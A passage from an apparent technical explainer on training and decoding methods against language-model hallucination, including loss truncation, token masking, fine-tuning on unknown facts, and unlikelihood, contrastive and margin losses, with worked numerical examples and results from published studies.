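The theorems cover base models that sample from their own probabilities. They don't directly give an error rate for greedy decoding or low-temperature sampling, which change the output distribution. The error rate also depends on the questions. Kalai and colleagues assume that prompts have the same distribution as in training, and expect even higher error rates when they don't. That seems right for strange prompts, but people who asked mostly about Einstein and other celebrities would get fewer wrong birthdays than the singleton rate for all birthdays suggests.

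OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable. Its example is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Santosh Vempala said that training after the base stage could in principle bring the hallucination rate down to zero. He blamed its failure to do so on tests that score an abstention no better than an error. A model that avoids hallucinating must have a large δ if the bound would otherwise be high. It has to say "I don't know" more often than its training text did, and continued cross-entropy training on that text would push it back towards guessing.

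## Training on references that are false or unknown to the model

Cross-entropy training raises the probability of the reference token whether or not the model should generate it. If the reference includes details that aren't in its source, as the BBC journalists' summaries often did, training rewards the model for adding such details. If the reference is true but the model doesn't know the fact, training may reward guessing.

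### Dropping high-loss examples

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, studied Gigaword, a collection of news text paired with headlines. In one example, the text reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds that businesses can get it on "Thursday", though the text doesn't mention a day. A model can learn to predict "Thursday" by memorising the article or by learning to add days of the week to headlines. If it learns to add days, it will produce wrong ones for other articles.

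Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% needed facts missing from the text. The average loss on these was 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest. They therefore used high loss as a sign of a bad reference, in a procedure called loss truncation:

1. Train on all the data with the ordinary loss. Early in training, a high loss reveals little about whether an example is bad.
2. Record the losses on the last 10,000 examples and find the cut-off that separates the highest fraction, c, from the rest.
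3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the cut-off.

The mathematical case for this starts from the fact that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few strange references can dominate it. Total variation distance, another measure of the gap between the model's distribution and the data's, can't exceed 1. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

(total variation distance)² ≤ K/2 + 2c + c²

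where K is the amount by which the model's average loss on the remaining data exceeds the lowest achievable loss. If c is 0.1 and the model fits the remaining data perfectly, the distance is at most 0.46. But the headline experiments used a c of 0.6, which makes the right-hand side at least 1.56 and the guarantee empty. By the paper's definition, that setting also drops 60% of the examples when only about 35% needed outside facts, so at least two-fifths of the dropped headlines were probably sound.

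The case for truncation therefore depends on the experimental results. Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. Headlines from the model trained with truncation averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the journalists' own headlines and 3.51 for an ordinarily trained model using beam search, a decoding method that looks for a high-probability sequence. However, the model trained with truncation also used a second filter, which generated many headlines and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. The researchers didn't report a factual rating for truncation alone, so the gain may come as much from the filter as from the training.

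Loss is also an unreliable sign of falsehood. In the Australian example, a document that names Canberra has a loss of 1.61 at that position, and one that names Sydney has a loss of 0.51. If the other tokens had equal losses, a cut-off between the two documents' losses would drop the true document and keep the false one.

### Masking unsupported words

Dropping a whole headline because of "Thursday" also discards its accurate words about Microsoft. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, instead cancelled the loss on individual words:

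loss = −(M_1 ln p_1 + M_2 ln p_2 + …)

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th reference word, and M_i is 1 if the article supports that word and 0 if it doesn't. At a masked position, where M_i is 0, the gradient on every logit is zero, so the loss there no longer raises the probability of "Thursday" but doesn't lower it either.

The masked word stays in the prefix that the model uses to predict the next word. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, tried deleting such words from the training text and got worse results, probably because too many sentences became ungrammatical.

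Goyal and Durrett used a detector to decide which tokens to mask. For each pair of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, it predicts whether the article supports the relationship. They trained it on 2,000 of the XSum summaries that Maynez's annotators had marked. Detectors trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names, were 51% to 54% accurate on these summaries, where guessing would score 50%. Training on the human labels raised accuracy to 79%.

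The detector still made many mistakes. It found 84% of the words that people had marked, but 62% of the words it flagged were marked ones, so nearly two in five masked words were probably supported. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers chose the best version of the detector using the same test data.

They then trained three versions of the BART summariser on 50,000 XSum examples. The first two columns of results come from the detector, and the last comes from seven people who judged summaries of 50 articles.

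| Training | Words flagged as unsupported | Summaries flagged | Judged factual by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1% |
| Masking | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5% |

Masking did best on every measure. The human judgements are more convincing than the detector's scores, because the same detector had set the masks, but they cover only 50 articles. More than half of the judgements on summaries from the model trained with masking were still negative.

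Zhou and colleagues applied masking to translation from Chinese to English. They had only 870 translated sentences from patents, but 2.9 million untranslated ones. One model translated the untranslated sentences and a second model trained on the results, so the first model's hallucinations became the second model's references. Masking the words that a detector flagged raised the BLEU score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 19.3 to 20.3 and cut the share of hallucinated words from 10.0% to 6.4%. Dropping whole high-loss sentences gave a BLEU score of 19.9 and a hallucination rate of 8.3%. The hallucination rates again come from the researchers' own detector, but BLEU compares the output with human translations, which is a separate check.

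Masking is less useful when the whole reference is wrong. On noisy web data, Zhou and colleagues improved translation from both Sinhala and Nepali, but the Nepali scores fell sharply once the training set exceeded two million English words. They suspected that many of the added pairs were mismatched, with a source that wasn't Nepali or a target that wasn't English. Dropping such pairs makes more sense than masking them.

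Both repairs select for faithfulness to the source, so they also discard true statements that the source doesn't contain. In later work, Gu and colleagues' *Mask-DPO* (2025) applies masking to preference pairs, and researchers who study fine-tuning still drop whole examples, but choose them by whether the model already knows the answer.

### Schulman's argument about guessing

A correct reference can still be a bad training example if the model doesn't know the fact it contains. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in an April 2023 lecture, *RL and Truthfulness*. According to The Decoder, he compared the facts a model learns in pre-training to a graph, and fine-tuning to learning a small function that reads from it. Training on the answer "Sci-Fi" for the genre of Star Wars teaches the model to report what it knows, provided the graph contains that fact. But if the name of the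 spin-off film about Han Solo is missing from the graph, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to give a title when it doesn't know one.

The cross-entropy loss shows how this could happen. Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone it has no information about. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.50 and divides the rest evenly among 365 dates, so the loss on the correct date is 6.59. Moving all the probability from "I don't know" evenly onto the dates cuts the loss to 5.90. The model has learned nothing about this person, but it is now more likely to name a date, and may also be more likely to do so when asked about other people.

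The people who write fine-tuning answers usually can't tell which facts a model knows. In *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao pointed out that imitation makes a model overconfident when the demonstrator knows more than it does, and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model imitates a larger one's answers.

### Sorting facts into known and unknown

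In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a model on answers it didn't know. They first had to establish what the model knew. They used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They used these 170 answers to place the question in one of four categories.

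| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
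| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

For the invented Australian model, "Canberra" would almost certainly be WeaklyKnown if the prompts left the probabilities unchanged, because sampling sometimes produces it and greedy decoding never does.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, and tested it on held-out questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the Known ones. Its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked after five to ten epochs (passes through the training set), when it had learned most of the Known answers but few of the Unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had learned all the answers of both kinds, and its accuracy on the held-out questions had fallen.

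Accuracy fell most when every training answer was Unknown. Overall test accuracy dropped from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt, it dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%. When every training answer was HighlyKnown, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions hardly changed, from 98.7% to 98.4%.

A simple formula accounted for most of the variation in test accuracy:

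accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share Known and learned) − 8.3 × (share Unknown and learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half the set is Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% when the model has learned only the Known half and 36.4% when it has learned everything. The actual figures for such a set were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both are slightly higher than predicted, but the drop between them is almost the same.

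Early stopping avoided most of the damage. Removing the Unknown questions made little difference at that point, but it largely prevented the decline that came with further training. A model trained only on MaybeKnown questions scored 43.6% overall at early stopping, compared with 40.5% for one trained only on HighlyKnown questions, mainly because it did better on other MaybeKnown questions. A filter should therefore keep facts that the model gets right only some of the time.

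### Guessing or forgetting

These results support Schulman's practical advice more clearly than his explanation. His argument predicts that a model will answer when it should decline. In Gekhman and colleagues' main experiments, the fine-tuned model answered every question, so the experiments could not show whether it had become more willing to guess. The researchers measured whether it lost answers it had previously known, which could happen if new facts overwrote old ones. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question absent from the training set. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers, but forgetting could also have spread to those questions.

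Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence for a learned habit in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in its unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know", should therefore change how the model answers unfamiliar questions.

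In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on invented biographies and found both overconfidence and forgetting. The model first learned how common particular birthplaces, employers and other details were. After a period of little progress, it began to learn facts about individuals, and at the same stage it became overconfident about people it had never encountered.

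Suppose that biographies mention 50 universities equally often. For a stranger, meaning someone absent from the training data, the best prediction gives each university a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. An overconfident model that puts 0.90 on one university at random and divides the rest evenly among the others has an average loss of 6.07. Zucchet and colleagues found that as the model learned about the people in its training data, its loss on strangers rose above the best achievable level. Every training biography was correct by construction, so neither false references nor fine-tuning had caused the errors. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned, which suggests that it retained some signal of what it knew.

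When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the earlier ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Early stopping would be much less useful here than in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, where the damage came late. The two studies differ in model size, training data and format, and it isn't clear which difference matters most.

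### Facts of a wholly new type

Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in the whole training set. In November 2025, Dang, Hu and colleagues showed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that how those facts are distributed also matters. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and degree subject, and taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters about 2,000 of them. They used facts about 1,000 of these people as known training data and facts about the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model.

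Fine-tuning worked well when the model already knew the facts for all four attributes. When the researchers replaced all the facts about one attribute with unknown ones, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real questions from Wikidata.

They then replaced only some of the known facts of one type with unknown ones. If the remaining known facts stayed in the training set, accuracy declined slowly at first. If they were removed, leaving only unknown examples of that type, even a small number of unknown facts severely reduced accuracy. Removing the known facts also gives the model less practice with that type of question, which weakens the comparison. But accuracy on the Wikidata questions fell as well, and lack of practice with one type is less likely to explain that.

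The damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.6% on tasks that used similar words with a different meaning, but by only 6.7% on tasks that used different words with the same meaning.

Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from earlier tokens. Training on unknown facts made the model give less weight to the person's name. Penalising changes in the output of the attention layers reduced the loss of accuracy on the affected type. Zucchet and colleagues instead attribute the forgetting to overwritten memories in the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. They found that attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the forgetting in a network with no attention. Both mechanisms may operate,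 to different degrees in different models.

Dang and colleagues also tested a way to restore lost accuracy, which they call KnownPatch. They trained on unknown facts first and saved a small set of known facts for the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. KnownPatch needs only a few facts that the model knows, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' filter requires 170 answers for every training question. However, a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts would need to check that it still recalls them after the final stage.

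### From short questions to ordinary fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune chat models on a mixture of tasks with long answers, and a single answer may combine facts the model knows with others it doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues used one model and answers of a few words. They acknowledge that their filter would need adapting for longer text, and that they didn't test a mixture of tasks. Their largest drops in performance came after 50 epochs, far more than is typical. But Dang and colleagues normally trained for three epochs and still found severe damage, so a short run isn't necessarily safe.

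The nearest evidence on ordinary fine-tuning comes from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues cite. It compared fine-tuning on responses that a pre-trained model wrote from memory with fine-tuning on responses it wrote using retrieved documents. The second set made the fine-tuned model less factual, probably because the documents introduced facts it didn't know. Gekhman and colleagues also report that Meta aligned Llama 3's fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pre-training.

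The risk probably depends on what a developer is trying to teach. A general set of instructions mixes familiar and unfamiliar facts, which did less harm in Dang and colleagues' tests. A company that fine-tunes a model on its product catalogue is closer to the worst case in those tests, since every price and part number may be new to the model. None of these experiments measures how many of a deployed chatbot's errors come from fine-tuning on unknown facts. Zucchet and colleagues' model was already overconfident about unfamiliar people before fine-tuning.

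## Losses that lower the probability of chosen wrong tokens

Masking a false reference doesn't make any particular wrong answer less likely, and the cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of every competing token, even those that could lead to a true sentence. Several research groups have therefore added a loss term that penalises specific competing tokens, called negative candidates.

### The unlikelihood loss

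Welleck and colleagues developed the unlikelihood loss to stop models from repeating themselves. When their model continued a text by greedy decoding, 43% of its short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For one negative candidate with probability p_neg, their loss at a single position is

loss = −ln p_ref − α ln(1 − p_neg)

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, and the second is the unlikelihood loss, weighted by α. The unlikelihood loss is zero when the candidate has a probability of 0 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. Each further candidate adds another unlikelihood term. With "Canberra" as the reference token, "Sydney" as the candidate and a weight of 1, the loss is 1.61 + 0.92 = 2.53.

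The penalty pushes the candidate's logit down by α × p_neg and pushes the other logits up by the same total, divided in proportion to their probabilities. Sydney's logit gets an extra push of −0.60. Canberra has half of the 0.40 probability shared by the other three cities, so its logit gets half of the upward push. The last column gives the probabilities after adding each total push to its logit once.

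| Next token | Probability | Push from cross-entropy | Push from penalty | Total push | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.30 | +1.10 | 0.604 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 | 0.182 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.225 | +0.075 | 0.163 |
| Perth | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.075 | +0.025 | 0.052 |

"Canberra" now leads comfortably, at 0.604 instead of the 0.468 it would reach with cross-entropy alone. But "Melbourne" and "Perth", which are just as wrong as "Sydney", have also become more likely. For any token i that is neither the reference nor the candidate, the total push is

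push_i = −p_i × (1 − α × p_neg / (1 − p_neg))

This becomes positive when p_neg exceeds 1/(1 + α). At a weight of 1, which is the case Welleck and colleagues describe, the threshold is 0.50, and the probability of "Sydney" is above it. At a weight of 4 the threshold falls to 0.20, so a heavier penalty more often raises the logits of wrong answers that are not penalised. In the example, any weight below two-thirds would lower the logits of "Melbourne" and "Perth". Their probabilities could still rise, because the softmax denominator also falls. At a weight of 0.6, for instance, the probability of "Melbourne" would go from 0.150 to 0.154.

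The rise is short-lived if training continues on the same sentence. "Sydney" is below the threshold after one step, so the next step pushes "Melbourne" and "Perth" down again. The penalty also weakens as the token's probability falls. At a weight of 1, it pushes the logit for "Sydney" down by 0.60 when the token's probability is 0.60, but by only 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. A loss that minimised ln p_neg would instead push hardest on candidates that were already improbable, and would have no lower limit.

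Another difficulty is that when there are several candidates, the penalty on one can raise the logit of another, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. Suppose that "Melbourne" is a candidate as well as "Sydney". The penalty on "Melbourne" pushes its logit down by 0.15, but the penalty on "Sydney" pushes it up by 0.225, so together they raise it by 0.075. The cross-entropy loss pushes it down by 0.15, so Melbourne's logit still falls, but by half as much as it would with no penalties. If "Sydney" had a probability above two-thirds, the logit of a second candidate would rise even with the cross-entropy loss included.

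### Candidates from the context

Welleck and colleagues treat every token that appears earlier in the text, except the reference token, as a candidate for the penalty. This needs no labels and helps reduce repetition, but it does little to prevent factual errors. After "The capital of Australia is", the candidates would be the five words of the prefix, which include no wrong cities. In summarisation, extending the rule to the source article would penalise the words that a faithful summary should reuse.

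"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" also applies the penalty to text that the model has generated. The model continues a passage, and the loss penalises each token in a repeated word sequence. This helps with exposure bias, because the penalised tokens follow prefixes that the model has generated. Fewer than 1,500 training updates reduced repetition substantially. A developer could do the same for hallucination by having a detector mark the wrong tokens in generated answers. However, a detector that marks "Sydney" as wrong for Australia's capital doesn't supply the correct answer, "Canberra", and the penalty alone would raise the probability of "Melbourne" nearly as much as that of "Canberra".

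*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the loss to contradictions, using sentence pairs from conversations between people playing invented characters. Crowdworkers had tagged the sentences with the relations they expressed, and each pair's label (agreement, neutral or contradiction) followed from those tags, so nobody had judged the pairs directly.

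The researchers fine-tuned a dialogue model that had been pre-trained on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit. They used cross-entropy on about 310,000 pairs whose second sentence agreed with the first or was neutral, and the unlikelihood loss on 110,000 contradictory pairs. The table gives the perplexity of the second sentence, which is e to the power of the average loss per token, so a higher value means a less probable sentence. The last two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to an acceptable sentence than to a contradictory one.

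| Second sentence | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, unlikelihood | Preferred to a contradiction, ordinary training | Preferred to a contradiction, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Agrees, matched only by its tags | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradicts | 12.5 | 248.9 | | |

Before this training, the model gave the contradiction a higher probability than a neutral sentence more than 80% of the time. Li and colleagues think this was partly because contradictions reuse many words from the first sentence. The training had less effect when the model had a whole conversation as context. In that setting, the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model gave neutral sentences the higher probability 70% of the time, up from about 37%. Perplexity on ordinary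 conversation rose only slightly, from 11.4 to at most 11.9.

One pair of examples shows that the model learned to use the context. After a speaker said they did not like running, "I love running" had a perplexity of 227 and "I despise running" had a perplexity of 9. After the speaker said they did like running, the perplexities were 3 and 247. A penalty that just made "love" less likely everywhere could not have produced this reversal.

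The penalty covers every token of a contradictory reply, including harmless ones such as "I" and "running". Cross-entropy raises the probability of these words again when they occur in the acceptable replies, which probably limits the damage. A more serious limitation is that the contradiction tests measured only the probabilities of sentences supplied by the researchers, not how often the model's own replies contradicted the conversation. The tests also didn't measure factual accuracy.

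The loss can even work against faithfulness. Yang, Lin and colleagues used it to discourage copying in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023). They gave dialogue models a passage of relevant knowledge and measured how much of each reply consisted of words shared with the passage in the same order. The average was 44% for LLaMA-7B and 24% for people. At each position, their loss penalises the most probable token from the passage, unless it is the reference token. The penalty is multiplied by a factor that rises with the penalised token's probability, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.05 to 1.31 at 0.60.

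Penalising copied tokens may make conversation more natural, but text copied from a source passage is usually faithful to it. A developer who wants faithful answers needs instead to penalise plausible tokens that the passage doesn't support.

Yang and colleagues also cite a concern that a large weight could lower the reference token's probability late in training, because a lower probability would shrink the gradient. The formula gives no reason to expect this at a single position, since training minimises the loss, not the size of the gradient, and the penalty always pushes the reference token's logit up. The probability could still fall indirectly because prompts share parameters.

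### Candidates from altered summaries and uncertain output

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, generated whole wrong summaries automatically. One of their reference summaries describes a short-eared owl that was found emaciated in Flintshire and is now recovering. They produced wrong versions in several ways:

- They replaced a name with another of the same type from the article, which moved the owl to Bettisfield. This produces intrinsic hallucinations only, since the new name comes from the source.
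- They blanked out the name and had BART fill the gap without seeing the article, which put the owl in South Yorkshire. This tends to produce extrinsic hallucinations in the source-based sense, but some drift so far from the article that a model can easily recognise them.
- They gave a summariser the article and the start of the reference summary, and had it write the rest. This version had the owl found in Nottinghamshire.
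- They collected the summariser's own output and kept a summary as a negative example if the first token of any proper noun or number had a low probability.

Cao and Wang based the last method on 600 machine summaries in which two annotators had marked the errors. The models tended to give lower probabilities to names and numbers that were unsupported and wrong. For example, BART named Manchester City as the opponent in Wayne Rooney's testimonial match. The article didn't support that name, and its first token had a probability of 0.10. "Wayne" wasn't in the article either, but it was true and had a probability of 0.92. Selecting by low probability may therefore spare some true additions. This agrees with Cao, Dong and Cheung's finding that probabilities help to separate true additions from false ones.

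The same method would fail on a confident error. The table applies each source of candidates to the Australian example.

| Source of candidates | Would it select "Sydney"? |
|---|---|
| Earlier words in the text | No, because the prefix names no city |
| Contradictions of the context | Only if the context names the right capital |
| Names swapped in from the source | Only if the source mentions Sydney |
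| Names that a model fills in without the source | Probably, since Sydney is a plausible answer |
| The model's low-confidence output | Probably not, at a probability of 0.60; "Canberra", at 0.20, is at greater risk |

A more direct method is to collect the model's answers, check them against a trusted record and penalise the wrong ones. This would reliably select "Sydney" for the penalty, but it requires an accurate judge for every question.

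### The contrastive token loss

Jiang and colleagues attribute the side effects of the unlikelihood loss to its form, which lowers a candidate's probability without comparing it with the reference. Their contrastive token loss compares the two logits directly. For one candidate, it is

loss = ln(1 + exp(z_neg − z_ref))

In the example, exp(z_neg − z_ref) is 12/4 = 3, so the loss is ln 4, or 1.39. This is the cross-entropy loss the model would have if "Canberra" and "Sydney" were the only tokens. "Canberra" would then have a probability of 0.25, and the pushes would be +0.75 on its logit and −0.75 on Sydney's. The formula doesn't contain the other logits, so the pushes on them are zero.

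Jiang and colleagues train with this loss and cross-entropy together. The table gives the combined pushes and their effect after one step.

| Next token | Contrastive push | Total with cross-entropy | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.75 | +1.55 | 0.739 |
| Sydney | −0.75 | −1.35 | 0.122 |
| Melbourne | 0 | −0.15 | 0.101 |
| Perth | 0 | −0.05 | 0.037 |

The probabilities of all three wrong answers fall. This result requires the cross-entropy loss, because a token's probability can change even when its logit doesn't. With the contrastive loss alone, the probability of "Melbourne" would rise from 0.15 to 0.165, because lowering the logit for "Sydney" would reduce the softmax denominator by more than raising the logit for "Canberra" would increase it.

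With several candidates, the loss adds one exponential per candidate inside the logarithm, and penalising one candidate no longer pushes the others up. If "Melbourne" were a second candidate, the pushes would be +0.79 on Canberra, −0.63 on Sydney and −0.16 on Melbourne.

The size of the push depends only on the ratio between the candidate's probability and the reference token's. If "Canberra" had 0.01 and "Sydney" 0.03, the pushes would still be +0.75 and −0.75, whereas the unlikelihood penalty on "Sydney" would be only 0.03. The contrastive loss is therefore better suited to ranking the right answer above a particular wrong one, but it doesn't ensure that the right answer also ranks above tokens that weren't chosen as candidates.

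Jiang and colleagues tested the losses on repetition, using the preceding 60 tokens as candidates. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and measured the share of four-word sequences that were repeats under greedy decoding. The share was 50.9% with cross-entropy alone, 33.9% with the unlikelihood penalty on training text, 14.4% with the penalty on generated text as well, and 0.8% with the contrastive loss. In human writing it was 1.1%. Perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.7 on long passages and from 26.0 to 64.0 on short ones. The researchers attribute the larger rise to a mismatch in length between training and test passages.

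Text that doesn't repeat itself can still be false. In one of the paper's examples, the prefix describes a man who married in about 752. In the contrastively trained model's continuation, Henry VIII grants permission for construction in 758, about 750 years before he became king. The researchers present this sample as an improvement because it repeats itself less than the alternative. They didn't test whether the loss reduces hallucination when the tokens chosen as wrong are factual errors.

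### A margin over a model that ignores the source

In translation, a model may continue its own partial translation fluently while neglecting the source sentence. Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to discourage this without naming any wrong tokens. They trained a second model that sees only the partial translation, and defined the margin as

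margin = p_translation(reference) − p_language(reference)

where p_translation is the probability from the translation model and p_language is the probability from the second model. A small margin suggests that the source sentence has contributed little to the prediction. The best version of their loss adds this amount to the cross-entropy at each position:

extra loss = λ × (1 − p_translation) × (1 − margin⁵) / 2

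They set the weight λ to 5 or 8, depending on the languages.

Suppose the reference token is "Canberra" and the second model gives it a probability of 0.20. If the translation model gives it 0.25, the margin is 0.05 and the extra loss is 0.375 before weighting. If the translation model gives it 0.90, the margin is 0.70 and the extra loss falls to 0.042.

The comparison with the second model has little effect on these numbers. If that model had given "Canberra" 0.05 instead of 0.20, the first extra loss would still be 0.375, because the fifth power of a small margin is almost zero. Near a margin of zero, the extra term mostly falls as the reference token's probability rises. It lowers the competing tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as cross-entropy does, and adds very little when the reference token is improbable.

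An experiment by Miao and colleagues fits this reading. In Chinese-to-English translation, training with the margin loss gave a BLEU score of 26.94 out of 100. Removing the factor (1 − p_translation) lowered the score to 25.85, slightly below the 25.90 from training the two models together without the margin loss. A test that kept this factor and removed the second model would show how much comparing the two models contributes.

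The researchers also built a version that ignores sentence pairs in which the share of reference tokens with negative margins exceeds a cut-off of 30% or 40%. In one such pair, the Chinese sentence says two people are twins but have very different characters, while the supposed English translation asks how somebody's mother kept the peace between two very different men. Like loss truncation, this version drops whole examples with bad references. The table gives the BLEU scores.

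| Training | English to German | English to French | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 27.22 | 41.07 | 25.75 |
| Joint training with the second model | 27.97 | 41.14 | 25.90 |
| Margin loss | 28.47 | 41.56 | 26.94 |
| Margin loss, ignoring bad pairs | 28.58 | 41.70 | 27.25 |

The full method gained 1.36, 0.63 and 1.50 points over the ordinary loss. More than half of the German gain came from joint training, while most of the French and Chinese gains came from the margin loss.

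Three annotators also rated translations of 100 Chinese sentences from 1 to 5. Average adequacy (agreement with the source) rose from 4.04 to 4.41, and fluency from 4.66 to 4.91. These ratings are better evidence of faithfulness than BLEU scores, but they average over all kinds of inadequacy, so they don't show whether complete hallucinations became rarer.

### Contrast between whole summaries

Cao and Wang used their wrong summaries to compare the unlikelihood loss with a contrastive loss of their own. For each article, they made a second correct summary by translating the reference into German and back. They then represented each summary as a single vector by averaging the outputs of the model's last layer over all its tokens and passing the result through a small network. For two correct summaries i and j, the loss is

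loss = −ln [exp(sim(i, j)) / Σ exp(sim(i, k))]

where sim measures the similarity of two vectors on a scale from −1 to 1, and the sum runs over every summary k of the article, correct or wrong, except i itself. Suppose that the two correct summaries have a similarity of 0.9, and that two wrong summaries each have a similarity of 0.8 to the first. The loss is 1.03. If training reduces the similarity of the wrong ones to 0.2, it drops to 0.69.

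This loss acts on the model's internal vectors and contains no token probabilities, so it does not determine whether the logit for "Sydney" rises or falls. It can change the output only through parameters that the cross-entropy loss also trains, and the researchers always combine the two losses.

They fine-tuned BART on XSum and on CNN/Daily Mail, another collection of news summaries, using seven sets of wrong summaries for each. The contrastive loss scored higher than the unlikelihood loss on QuestEval in 12 of these 14 comparisons, and in 11 of 14 with PEGASUS, a newer summariser. QuestEval generates questions from both the article and the summary, and checks whether the questions from one can be answered from the other.

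The differences were small. On XSum, BART's QuestEval score was 33.09 with cross-entropy alone, between 33.15 and 33.35 with the contrastive loss, and between 30.86 and 33.21 with the unlikelihood loss. Five of the seven unlikelihood versions of BART scored below cross-entropy alone, but six of the seven PEGASUS versions scored above it on the same articles. The unlikelihood loss was therefore less reliable than the contrastive loss, though it did not consistently lower scores. QuestEval is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the share of erroneous words in XSum summaries was −0.43.

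Human judges found a clearer benefit from both losses. Three people compared BART's summaries of 100 XSum articles with those from ordinary training.

| Training | More factual | Tied | Less factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, names filled in by BART | 26.3% | 62.0% | 11.7% |
| Contrastive, low-confidence summaries | 31.3% | 61.7% | 7.0% |
| Contrastive, summaries of other articles | 21.7% | 68.0% | 10.3% |

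The first two rows differ in both their wrong summaries and their losses, so we can't tell which caused the difference in results. The last row is a useful control because its negative examples were the other summaries in the same training batch. On XSum, these did worse than the low-confidence summaries. On CNN/Daily Mail, the judges found hardly any difference between the two, with 20.7% and 20.0% of summaries rated more factual, so carefully chosen errors may not be necessary for every kind of article.

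The judges also found that the contrastive models replaced an error with correct information more often than the unlikelihood model did. But the summaries contained slightly less information that was true and came from outside the article. On XSum, the judges compared all three kinds of summary with the ordinary ones and rated each kind less informative more often than more informative.

### The same contrast at generation time

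Contrastive decoding applies a similar comparison without any training. The program runs the model twice, once normally and once under conditions that should make hallucination more likely, such as with a blurred image. It then doubles the normal logits and subtracts the second run's logits from them, which lowers the scores of tokens that score higher in the second run. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) tested the idea on models that describe images. With the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 57.4% of captions produced by ordinary sampling mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 57.2% for a method that adds noise to the image and 51.8% for one that keeps only the least informative parts of it. When the researchers replaced each method's adjustments with random numbers of similar size, the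 rates were 51.4% and 51.5%. Greedy decoding did best, at 50.0%, and it also beat the contrastive methods on the two other models tested. The researchers conclude that the apparent benefit came from an accompanying rule that excludes improbable tokens, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding. The random-number test covered only one model, and the researchers counted objects from only 80 categories. The results are a good reason to test any contrastive method against random negatives, though they don't show that contrastive training fails.

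### Later approaches

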